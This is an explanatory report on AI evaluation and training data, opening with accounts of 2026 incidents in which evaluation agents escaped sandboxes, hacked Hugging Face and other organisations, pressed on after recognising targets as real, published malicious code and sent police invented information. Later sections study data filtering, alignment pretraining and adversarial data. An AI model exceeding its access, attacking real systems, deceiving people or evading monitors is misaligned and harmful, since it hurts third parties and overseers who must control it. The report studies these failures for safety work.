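In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations bypassed the controls separating them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents also broke into four other services.

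The evaluations had exposed the failure before it did this damage, but nobody acted on it in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or ignored several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. The behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). The AI evaluator METR and Redwood Research analysed the incident independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore can't confirm OpenAI's account of the earlier weeks.

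The incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of those runs had led to break-ins at three organisations. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation company had left a connection open. Neither company had checked the connection properly or monitored the runs as they happened.

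The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and continued even after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In its reasoning, it considered the possibility that this was a real attack, then dismissed it. An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the company was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

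Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, and a random sample of 1,000 would have had a 96% chance of missing all six. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the break-in.

### Which training stopped, and which resumed

Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. For several weeks, it also paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments used to train unreleased models. By 31 August, it had restarted the evaluations and most of the training, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some high-risk environments stayed closed until a person could review them or a better monitoring program was ready. The evaluations now have a new monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task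 and alerts a person.

Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to the summer's incidents, especially environments that reward cheating or can't be solved without it. In April, it had frozen changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for such problems. To test the connection, it trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating, then placed the model in simulated versions of the incidents. A second language model wrote the output of every command, so no real system was at risk. This is close to Reddy and colleagues' idea, with a language model as the simulator.

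The deliberately mistrained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. Before this training, the same model did not behave nearly as badly, and neither did Anthropic's public models. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding cheating can cause this kind of behaviour, but not that it caused the July break-ins.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. On 18 August, it said smaller-scale training was continuing but its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs were still on hold, Fortune reported. A second pause followed in September. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, OpenAI made that decision just hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites. But OpenAI later said, in a statement quoted in ETV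 Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that the pause began after a model found a way onto the internet on 20 September.

During the pause, OpenAI applied targeted generation to its own containment by having teams of agents attack its sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

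That assurance warrants some caution. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

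OpenAI's most advanced models now train in what it calls an "offline world", a saved copy of parts of the web. They can still use browsers and coding tools, but cannot reach live sites. OpenAI plans to keep them offline until its safeguards "justify broader internet access", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still listed sandboxes as its way of containing models during research.

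Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations in October, after a wider review found problems outside cybersecurity tests. In one run, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that when Anthropic tested new detection tools on the cases found so far, they blocked every one. This is weak evidence that the tools would block failures Anthropic has yet to find.

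### What containment hides

Unlike a live website, a saved one can't process an order, send a reply or change because of something an agent did an hour earlier, unless developers simulate those effects. Failures that depend on such responses may first appear after release. OpenAI says that training and "most evaluation" don't need the live internet, so some evaluation may. A simulation can also mislead developers if the model recognises it and behaves differently.

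Anthropic now asks evaluators to state in every prompt which systems an agent may access. This should prevent some accidents, but tests with these prompts won't show how the agent behaves when a user forgets to set limits.

Real-time monitoring can end a test before its most informative moment. In Anthropic's third incident, the research model eventually stopped by itself. A monitor that ended the run at the first sign of internet access would have protected the company, but Anthropic wouldn't have learned that the model could stop unprompted, or how far it would go first. Running the rest of the scenario in a simulation can recover part of that information.

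### Labellers, private data and hazardous text

Searching for failures in text can also harm people, even when no agent is involved, because a screen that works well selects more disturbing material for labellers to read. In OpenAI's moderation experiment, active learning gave labellers about twelve times as many undesired texts as random selection did.

Even harmless material can be hard on labellers. Rahtz and colleagues described their contractors' work as extremely monotonous, and some contractors reported mild motion sickness from a slow interface. They recommend paying well, allowing as many breaks as people need, and having many contractors work for short periods instead of a few for long ones. Reading about abuse or suicide is probably much worse, but we can't tell how much worse from a study of apples and blocks.

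Short sessions reduce each person's exposure but require more people, whose labels may be less consistent. Developers can also have a language model label everything first and show people only the cases it is uncertain about. People then read less, but they never see the failures that the model confidently mislabels as harmless.

Logged inputs can reveal personal information about the users who wrote them. OpenAI's moderation team masked personal information before scoring or labelling any text. But masking can also hide the failure. If a chatbot reveals a stranger's home address and a program replaces it with a blank, a labeller may not be able to tell whether the address was real or an obvious placeholder. Developers could let a small group see the original text when the masked version is unclear, but that group would then see some users' personal information.

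Test logs can also contain private data. Anthropic planned to publish only one transcript at first, with some details removed, to protect the organisations its models had attacked. It was also discussing an independent review in which METR would see all the transcripts. Most other researchers would have to rely on Anthropic's and METR's accounts.

Targeted generation can also create dangerous text. Anthropic's deliberately mistrained model gave advice on making biological weapons in order to satisfy an automatic grader, and Mythos 5's malicious package did real damage once it was online. A developer can limit the danger by deleting the harmful answer and training on the prompt with a refusal instead. But then nobody can recheck whether the answer was harmful, which matters because automatic judges can disagree as widely as they did about Rainbow Teaming's attacks. Deletion also removes the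 bad examples a developer would need to directly lower the probability of a rare answer. Keeping the answers in restricted storage avoids both problems, but outside researchers can't check them and a leak remains possible.

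## Does removing examples from a training set make a model more robust?

Developers remove examples from training sets for two main reasons. Some examples are so easy that a model can get them right using a shortcut, without learning the task. Others contain material the developer doesn't want the model to learn, such as details of dangerous viruses.

A model can be "more robust" in several ways, and removing training examples can improve one while worsening another. The model might do better on out-of-distribution inputs, or on inputs that someone has changed slightly, such as by swapping two letters. An outsider might also find it harder to use further training to restore what the developer removed.

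### Finding examples that are too easy

SNLI, the natural language inference collection that Kazoom and colleagues used, contains pairs of statements. People wrote the second statement of each pair, and their habits left patterns in the wording. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) gave a version of RoBERTa only the second statement, and it still chose the right answer 72% of the time. Random guessing among the three possible answers would get about 33%. A model that sees both statements can use the same patterns, and will then do badly on statements without them.

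AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", looks for such examples without anyone having to name the pattern. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a set of commonsense problems, and Le Bras and colleagues tested it more widely. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a strong model on a small part of the data (10% for SNLI) and use it to convert every other example into an embedding. Set aside the examples used for fine-tuning.
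2. Split the remaining examples at random into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a weak classifier, usually a linear one, on the embeddings in the training part, and have it predict the held-out labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with many random splits.
5. Give each example i a predictability score, p(i) = (correct predictions of i) / (all predictions of i).
6. Remove up to k of the examples with the highest scores, as long as they reach a threshold τ.
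7. Go back to step 2 with the examples that are left. Stop when fewer than k examples reach the threshold, or when the set has shrunk to a chosen size.

Suppose 40 of the splits hold out a particular pair, and 38 of those 40 classifiers label it correctly. Its score is 0.95, so with a threshold of 0.75 it is a candidate for removal. None of the 40 trained on the pair, so they must have used patterns it shares with other examples.

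AFLite's score doesn't separate examples that contain a shortcut from examples that are just easy. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove some easy examples along with the biased ones. Human accuracy fell from 88.1% on the original SNLI to 77.8% on the most heavily reduced version.

### Results on shortcuts

Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 182,000 and trained RoBERTa on the result. They also trained it on 182,000 pairs chosen at random, to separate the effect of choosing examples from the effect of having fewer. The largest differences appeared on HANS, a test built to catch models that rely on shared words. "The nurse thanked the pilot" doesn't imply "The pilot thanked the nurse", for example, although the words are the same. HANS has three kinds of pair:

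| How the second statement reuses the first | All 550,000 pairs | Random 182,000 | AFLite 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, any order | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| An unbroken run of words | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| A complete phrase or clause | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

Removing two-thirds of the data with AFLite made the model better, while removing the same amount at random made it worse, so the gain must come from the choice of examples. The model still got more than half of the pairs wrong in two of the three groups. The 38.5% figure is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 15 points across five training runs.

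AFLite worked less well on photographs. Le Bras and colleagues kept 40% of ImageNet and tested an image classifier on ImageNet-A, a set of unusual and difficult pictures. Accuracy fell from 20.6% with all the training data to 10.4% after AFLite filtering, which was still better than the 8.5% after random removal. One likely reason for the worse result is that RoBERTa had already learned from a large amount of text before it was trained on SNLI, whereas the image classifier learned only from ImageNet.

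### Removing data compared with adding it

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, compared AFLite with methods that add data. They tested natural language inference, question answering (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and recognition of handwritten digits. For each task they tried:

- adding other collections of examples for the same task;
- adding altered copies of the existing examples, known as data augmentation;
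- debiasing, which changes how the model trains so that it relies less on shortcuts;
- removing 90% of the examples with AFLite or an adapted version of it.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Altered" means ordinary test inputs after small changes, such as swapped letters or substituted words.

| Method | Inference, in-distribution | Inference, out-of-distribution | Inference, altered | Questions, out-of-distribution | Questions, altered | Digits, out-of-distribution |
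|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 89.6 | 61.7 | 79.7 | 32.9 | 59.5 | 46.0 |
| Other collections added | 87.8 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 42.7 | 61.0 | 47.4 |
| Altered copies added | 87.2 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 32.4 | 60.5 | 53.2 |
| Debiasing | 81.8 | 63.4 | 80.1 | 34.3 | 60.6 | 68.7 |
| 90% removed | 62.6 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 21.4 | 47.4 | 33.7 |

On language inference, removing examples gave the best average out-of-distribution accuracy, raising it from 61.7% to 65.8%, but in-distribution accuracy fell from 89.6% to 62.6%. Both comparisons are somewhat misleading.

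The average covers ten tests. On nine of them, the score for the reduced data is identical to the one Le Bras and colleagues had published for the 182,000-pair version, and the tenth differs by one point. The gain is therefore probably the result of removing two-thirds of the data, not 90%. All of the gain is on the three HANS tests, so AFLite weakened the shortcut that HANS tests for. The other seven tests average 68.4% both before and after removal.

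The 62.6% matches a different result from Le Bras and colleagues, who trained a model on 92,000 pairs, about 17% of SNLI, and tested it on pairs that AFLite had also selected for difficulty. The fall from 89.6% therefore reflects both a weaker model and a harder test. The scores on altered inputs suggest a smaller loss. The mildest alteration lowered the original model's score by only 0.2 points, and the AFLite model scored 72.3% on the same inputs, so it would probably have scored about 72% or 73% on unaltered ones.

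If so, the drop from 79.7% to 64.3% on altered inputs is mostly a general loss of accuracy. Alterations lowered the original model's accuracy by about 10 points and the AFLite model's by about 8. An automated attack needed nearly as many attempts to fool the AFLite model, 51.1 on average compared with 53.6 for the original. Removing examples led the model to make more mistakes, but it doesn't seem to have made the model much more sensitive to small changes.

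Removal had no such benefit on the other tasks. For question answering, Gokhale and colleagues trained models to guess the answer from the passage without seeing the question, and kept the 10% of examples on which the guesses were worst. Accuracy fell on every test. On digits, removing examples with AFLite lowered accuracy on all three out-of-distribution collections and under all ten attacks. Random subsets of the same size did better on the out-of-distribution digits, so AFLite's choice of examples did harm there beyond the loss of data.

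Adding data was safer than removing it. It never lowered average out-of-distribution accuracy by more than 0.6 points, and adding extra collections of data raised accuracy by almost 10 points on question answering. The best result on digits came from a debiasing method that also added variety, by showing the model randomly altered versions of each image.

A two-dimensional example from the same paper helps explain the difference. In two regions, a point's class could be predicted from its position, and AFLite removed every point in both. This eliminated the shortcut, but it also removed the data a model could have used to learn about those regions.

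### Removing hazardous text before pretraining

Language models first learn to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Later training can teach a model to refuse dangerous questions, but it often leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so anyone who can download the model's parameters can fine-tune it until it answers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous topics from the pretraining data makes a model harder to tamper with.

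They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and removed documents related to biological threats. A filter checked each document against a list of technical terms. The strictest version removed every document containing at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the main pretraining collection. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage of pretraining and restored those it labeled harmless. The team replaced the removed documents with other text, so every model trained on the same amount.

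The resulting models scored no better than chance on biological-threat questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The team then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology. The protection lasted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as in models protected only by later training. One of those later protections, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activations on dangerous topics. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles was enough to undo it, but did not affect the models trained without the dangerous text.

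O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a lot. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and a determined attacker could continue longer. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing time. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. When the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models could use it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied abstract.

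Removing whole documents is also imprecise, because a mostly harmless document can contain a few harmful sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, replaced medical tokens with a placeholder and left them out of the loss. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, it did only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as models grew, though even the largest was small by current standards.

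Token removal also withstood about ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining.

A developer may get better protection by also training against the unwanted text than by only deleting it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical text from the ordinary training data, then interrupted pretraining with steps of gradient ascent, which change the parameters to raise the loss on the unwanted text. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens from medical papers to make the model match an unfiltered one than if the text had only been removed. Stronger suppression trades off against performance on the text the developer wanted to keep.

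O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology documents to include errors, and mixed the results into the final stage of pretraining. This gave no convincing improvement over removal, and often raised scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the rewritten text made the models familiar enough with biology to guess some answers.

### Knowledge and behaviour

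Removing examples from a training set can take away a shortcut or a capability, but it doesn't show the model how to behave correctly on the inputs removed. Removal works well when the developer wants the model to lack certain knowledge. A model that has never seen the steps for growing a virus can't recite them, and it doesn't need examples of a better response. Removing insults is less suitable because the model may still produce a rude answer from ordinary words, and it has seen no examples of how to respond to an abusive user.

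O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar division to explain why earlier attempts to remove toxic text had mixed results. In two of those experiments, models trained on the cleaned data were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models that had seen the toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from one of the experiments and found that removing the toxic text did not consistently help them resist fine-tuning.

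However, removing examples doesn't always make later safety training harder. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data with medical tokens removed learned to refuse medical questions better than a model trained on all the data, though the filtered models still needed refusal training.

### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared removing examples with adding good ones. They worried that text about AI systems that lie or seize power might lead a language model to behave the same way. They pretrained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. For one, they removed almost all discussion of AI (9.3% of pretraining documents). For another, they kept everything and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted as their developers would want. For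 a third, the added documents showed AI systems behaving badly.

The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor could make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it pursue the system's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 scenarios based on articles, but not those in the 1,503 based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action, first after pretraining and then after all models had the same further training, which included safety examples. In the later test, the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

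| Pretraining data | Articles, before | Textbooks, before | Articles, after | Textbooks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Good examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Both | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% |
| Bad examples added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |

Removing examples helped, but adding good ones helped far more. Tice and colleagues point out that the good examples often describe an AI system considering a harmful action and rejecting it. After the removal, the model had hardly any examples of an AI system facing such a choice. Its answers on a separate personality test also moved closer to random guessing.

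The comparison is somewhat unfair to removal, because the team deleted good and neutral discussion of AI along with the bad. It also favours the synthetic documents, because there were about 2,800 of them on average for each article scenario. The textbook results show that the effect extends beyond those situations, but the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format. In a separate experiment, stories about admirable AI characters in everyday settings were much less effective. A model's choice between two written options is also weak evidence of how it would act if it could run commands.

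After further training, the model that had seen extra bad examples throughout pretraining chose the bad action less often than the model pretrained on data with AI discussion removed. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target. But when they added bad examples only during the last tenth of pretraining, the model still chose the bad action in 42.3% of article scenarios after further training. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

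Adding good examples lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability. The score was 49% with the original data, 48% after removal and 45% with good examples added throughout. Adding 500 million tokens of good examples in a short final stage reduced the drop to two points. After further training, that model chose the bad action in 9.4% of article scenarios, almost the same as when the good examples were present throughout.

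Once good examples were in the data, removal added little. Doing both gave slightly better results in the table, but slightly worse results on article scenarios when the prompt didn't tell the model how to behave (15.6% compared with 13.2%). Tice and colleagues judged the benefit too small to justify filtering a whole pretraining dataset, but they still see a use for removing text that would help a model evade oversight, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

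## Which trains better models: generated failures or inputs selected from real use?

Adding training examples tends to improve a model more than removing them. To get new examples, a developer could pay people to label prompts selected from the logs, or spend the same money on new prompts designed to make the model fail. Many experiments are relevant to this choice, but very few compare the two options directly.

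### What a fair comparison needs

To compare generated failures with inputs selected from real use, researchers can train one copy of a model on each and see which copy fails less. Both copies have to start out the same, because a weak model improves on almost any new data, and an example that one model gets wrong may barely improve another.

The two training sets should also match in either number of labels or cost. Matching the number of labels shows which kind of example improves the model more, but a developer deciding which kind to buy needs a comparison at equal cost. If generated examples cost a tenth as much, they can be the better purchase even if each one improves the model only a fifth as much.

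Many comparisons are flawed because the test set favors one of the models. A model will probably do well on inputs from the same source as its training data, whether that source is an attack generator or production use. Suppose a model trained on generated attacks fails on 2% of such attacks and on 1 in 10,000 ordinary prompts, while a model trained on production data fails on 20% of the attacks and 1 in 20,000 ordinary prompts. Which model looks better then depends on the test set. A fair test needs a random sample of ordinary use, since that is what users will send, and a set of attacks from people or programs that contributed to neither training set.

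### The price of one failure

Before any adversarial training, Redwood Research's injury classifier missed an injury in about 0.003% of random story snippets. Labellers would have to read roughly 30,000 snippets to find one such failure. Redwood estimated that this would cost about $10,000, or 33 cents a label. A contractor using Redwood's editing tools could produce a failure in 13 minutes, for about $8.

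By this estimate, writing a failure is over a thousand times cheaper than finding one by labelling a pool at random, but few developers would search that way. OpenAI's selection method raised the share of undesired text about twentyfold in several categories. If a similar method did the same for Redwood's failures, finding one would take about 1,500 labels and cost $500. To match the contractor's $8 per failure, the method would have to raise the failure rate about 1,250-fold, to one in every 24 labels.

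The two kinds of failure can also differ in how often users meet them. Common kinds of failure tend to turn up first in a random sample, so correcting what turns up should help with ordinary use. The contractors' failures came from whichever tricks they had discovered. Redwood also let them write any completion they liked, including sentences that its story generator would almost never produce, because it worried about systems that misbehave only in circumstances their developers find hard to construct. But training on such failures may do little to fix the ones users meet, and Redwood's test was too small to show whether it does.

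A developer who corrects only failures found at random leaves the model vulnerable to anyone who searches for rarer ones.

### OpenAI's training mixes

OpenAI tested both synthetic and production text while building its moderation classifier in 2022. Markov and colleagues trained the classifier on three collections, each of which included the one before:

- about 90,000 public examples;
- the public examples plus 69,000 curated synthetic ones;
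- all of these plus 60,000 labelled production texts.

The curated examples included templates such as "[subject] is selfish". A program replaced the subject with either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it safe. The classifier therefore couldn't classify these examples correctly from the insult alone.

The team trained each version three times and measured its average AUPRC on production texts:

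| Category | Public data | Synthetic data added | Production data also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

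The synthetic examples helped in seven categories and hurt in one. On average they raised AUPRC by 0.07, and the production texts raised it by another 0.26. The synthetic examples brought a larger gain than the production texts only for sexual content involving minors.

These results seem to favor real data, but the experiment didn't compare the two sources directly. The production texts were added last, and always alongside the synthetic examples, so we don't know how well they would have done alone or whether the synthetic examples still helped by the end. The production texts also took more labeling work, because people had to label them, whereas examples generated from a template come already labeled. The test set consisted of production texts, which is right for a classifier that will moderate production traffic but doesn't measure resistance to attacks that users haven't yet tried.

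In the same experiment, Markov and colleagues added 100,000 unlabeled production texts to the public examples. They trained a second network to predict from the classifier's internal features whether a text was public or from production, and trained the classifier to make that prediction difficult. This raised AUPRC for self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281 and for graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.453. It did better than the 69,000 synthetic examples in five of the eight categories. These results suggest that production data helped so much largely because the classifier had not been trained on text like OpenAI's traffic.

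After the classifier had labelled production texts, the method changed performance little on self-harm (0.621 to 0.632) and reduced it slightly on hate (0.843 to 0.818).

The quality of synthetic data also mattered more than its quantity. In a separate test, Markov and colleagues generated twice as many examples as their whole labelled training set contained. They took each label from the prompt or the examples in it, without having anyone check the result, and adding this data made the classifier worse. Earlier studies had reported gains from similar data, but many of them started with only a handful of real labels. For rare subcategories, however, the team generated new texts from real examples, had people label them and inspected them for bias, and this brought a noticeable improvement.

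### Writers who tried to fool a model

With a model in the loop, people write inputs while seeing how a live model responds. Two experiments from 2021 compared this with ordinary writing. Neither included inputs selected from real use. People wrote all the examples on request, so the ordinary ones are at best a stand-in for what users send.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned writers to three groups. Every writer read short Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions about each and highlighted the answers. One group tried to fool BERT, a language model from 2018, and another tried to fool ELECTRA, a similar model. The third group wrote questions without a model. Everyone earned 75 cents per passage, and the first two groups earned another 15 cents for each question the model got wrong.

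For each passage, the researchers took all the questions that had fooled BERT. They then took the same number at random from everything the BERT group had written, and the same number from the ordinary writers. This gave three training sets of about 11,300 questions on the same passages. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set, averaged over ten runs:

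| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same writers | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial questions but usually worsened them on other data. The last four rows are among the twelve outside datasets on which Kaushik and colleagues tested their models. When they trained BERT instead of RoBERTa, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results than training on adversarial ones on nine of the twelve, by more than 10 points on six of those.

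DROP is an exception that helps explain the other results. It tests reasoning about numbers, and people also wrote its questions to defeat a model. The writers who tried to fool BERT seem to have noticed that it was weak on numbers and good with names and dates. In samples of 100 questions from each group, 18 of theirs required numerical reasoning, compared with 7 from the ordinary writers. In the validation sets, 50 of the questions that fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary ones. Models trained on the adversarial sets therefore learned more about numbers and less about almost everything else.

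Training only on the questions that fooled BERT usually produced worse models than training on a random selection of the adversarial writers' questions, including many that BERT answered correctly. A developer who discards every unsuccessful attack may lose the examples that keep the training set balanced.

The training sets also differed in cost, even though they had the same number of questions. Writers produced roughly 50,000 questions to try to fool BERT, and about 13,600 of them went into the set that fooled it. At the study's pay rates, each of these cost about 70 cents, including pay for unsuccessful attempts, while an ordinary question cost 15 cents. The same money could have bought an ordinary training set more than four times as large.

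### Twenty rounds instead of one

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, asked what would happen if the writing continued for much longer. They used natural language inference with two possible answers: either a paragraph implies a statement or it doesn't. To make many rounds affordable, they used only ten paragraphs. In each of 20 rounds, writers produced 550 statements under each of three conditions:

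- no model in the loop;
- a fixed version of RoBERTa in the loop;
- a version of RoBERTa that the team retrained after every round on everything its writers had produced.

Other workers checked the labels, and the team discarded statements the workers disagreed on. For the test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 statements about the same paragraphs without feedback from a model. They tried to make the statements difficult and varied, but not specifically to fool RoBERTa.

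Models trained on ordinary statements were the most accurate for the first four rounds. After that, their accuracy levelled off, while models trained on adversarial statements kept improving. By the end, the model trained on statements written against the updated version made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the other. The model trained on statements written against the fixed version scored between the two. People scored 93.2%.

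The updated model forced writers to keep changing their approach. They fooled it less and less often, and their statements grew more grammatically complex. The other two groups' statements stayed about as complex throughout.

Adversarial statements took longer to write and check, so each cost about twice as much. The budget for twenty rounds of ordinary writing would cover only ten adversarial rounds. Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial writing better value, because the ordinary statements had stopped helping much. Some of the advantage was specific to the model that the writers had attacked. ALBERT, a newer model, reached 85.8% accuracy when trained on the adversarial statements and 83.1% when trained on the ordinary ones. That is about 16% fewer errors, compared with 26% fewer for the attacked model.

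### How both studies can be right

The studies agree about the early rounds of data collection, although their overall results look contradictory. Kaushik and colleagues collected a single round of questions against a fixed model, and ordinary writing trained better models on most outside tests. It also did better in Wallace and colleagues' early rounds. A small adversarial set concentrates on a few weaknesses, and a model learns more at first from examples that cover the whole task. Adversarial writing does better only after ordinary writers start to repeat themselves, which happens quickly when they write hundreds of statements about each paragraph.

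The tests also differed, because Wallace and colleagues tested their models on the same ten paragraphs that the writers had used. On two outside collections, HANS and part of MultiNLI, all three conditions gave about the same accuracy as the starting model, so twenty rounds of adversarial writing brought no gain on unfamiliar material, where Kaushik and colleagues had usually found a loss.

Wallace and colleagues also kept every statement that passed the label check, whether or not it fooled the model. Kaushik and colleagues' results suggest that this helped.

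This evidence favours adversarial writing when ordinary examples have stopped improving the model, the developer can retrain it often, and users will send inputs much like those the writers produce. It doesn't show how adversarial or ordinary writing compares with screened prompts from real users. A developer who keeps screening with the same model can also end up with prompts that focus on a few weaknesses, but those prompts can only be as strange as the ones users have sent.

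### Human and machine labels for the same money

The closest recent experiment with equal spending used newer models but didn't involve searching for failures. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to give helpful answers and to summarise posts. Each training example contained two responses and a label for the better one, which people had chosen in the human data. In the synthetic data, one language model wrote the conversations and another chose the better response.

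The human examples cost an estimated $1.30 each, compared with 1 cent for a synthetic helpfulness example and 2 cents for a synthetic summary. For $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness examples. Banerjee and colleagues compared the two at budgets from $100 to $1,000, and the synthetic examples matched or beat the human ones every time. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summaries.

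The test prompts came from two of the human collections, so the test set shouldn't have favoured synthetic data. The judge was a language model, so it might have favoured synthetic data by preferring answers written by other language models. But on 50 comparisons for each task, it agreed with two people about as often as they agreed with each other.

Adding more synthetic data soon stopped helping. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars' worth, and one model got worse at the highest synthetic budget. All the examples came from a single generator and a single labelling model, so the later ones probably added little new information.

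The low price of generated examples depends on letting a language model supply the label, so it does not follow that generated failures are also 130 times cheaper than human-labelled ones. Developers most need a person to check examples of rare and severe failures. If each check cost $1.30, $1,000 would buy about 760 examples of either kind, and any generated examples that failed the check would make the rest more expensive.

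Studies disagree on whether combining the two sources helps. Banerjee and colleagues divided $13,000 between human and synthetic examples in several ways, and almost every mixture did worse on average than the better of the two sources alone. *Synthline* (2025) trained classifiers to find defects in software requirements, and adding GPT-4o's synthetic examples to the real data raised precision from 0.310 to 0.575. But the standard deviation for training with GPT-4o data was 0.229, almost as large as the gain.

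The experiments also made different comparisons. With a fixed budget, spending more on one source leaves less for the other. *Synthline* instead added synthetic examples to an existing set of real ones, which is closer to the situation of a developer who has already labelled all the useful inputs in the pool.

### Retrieved images and generated images

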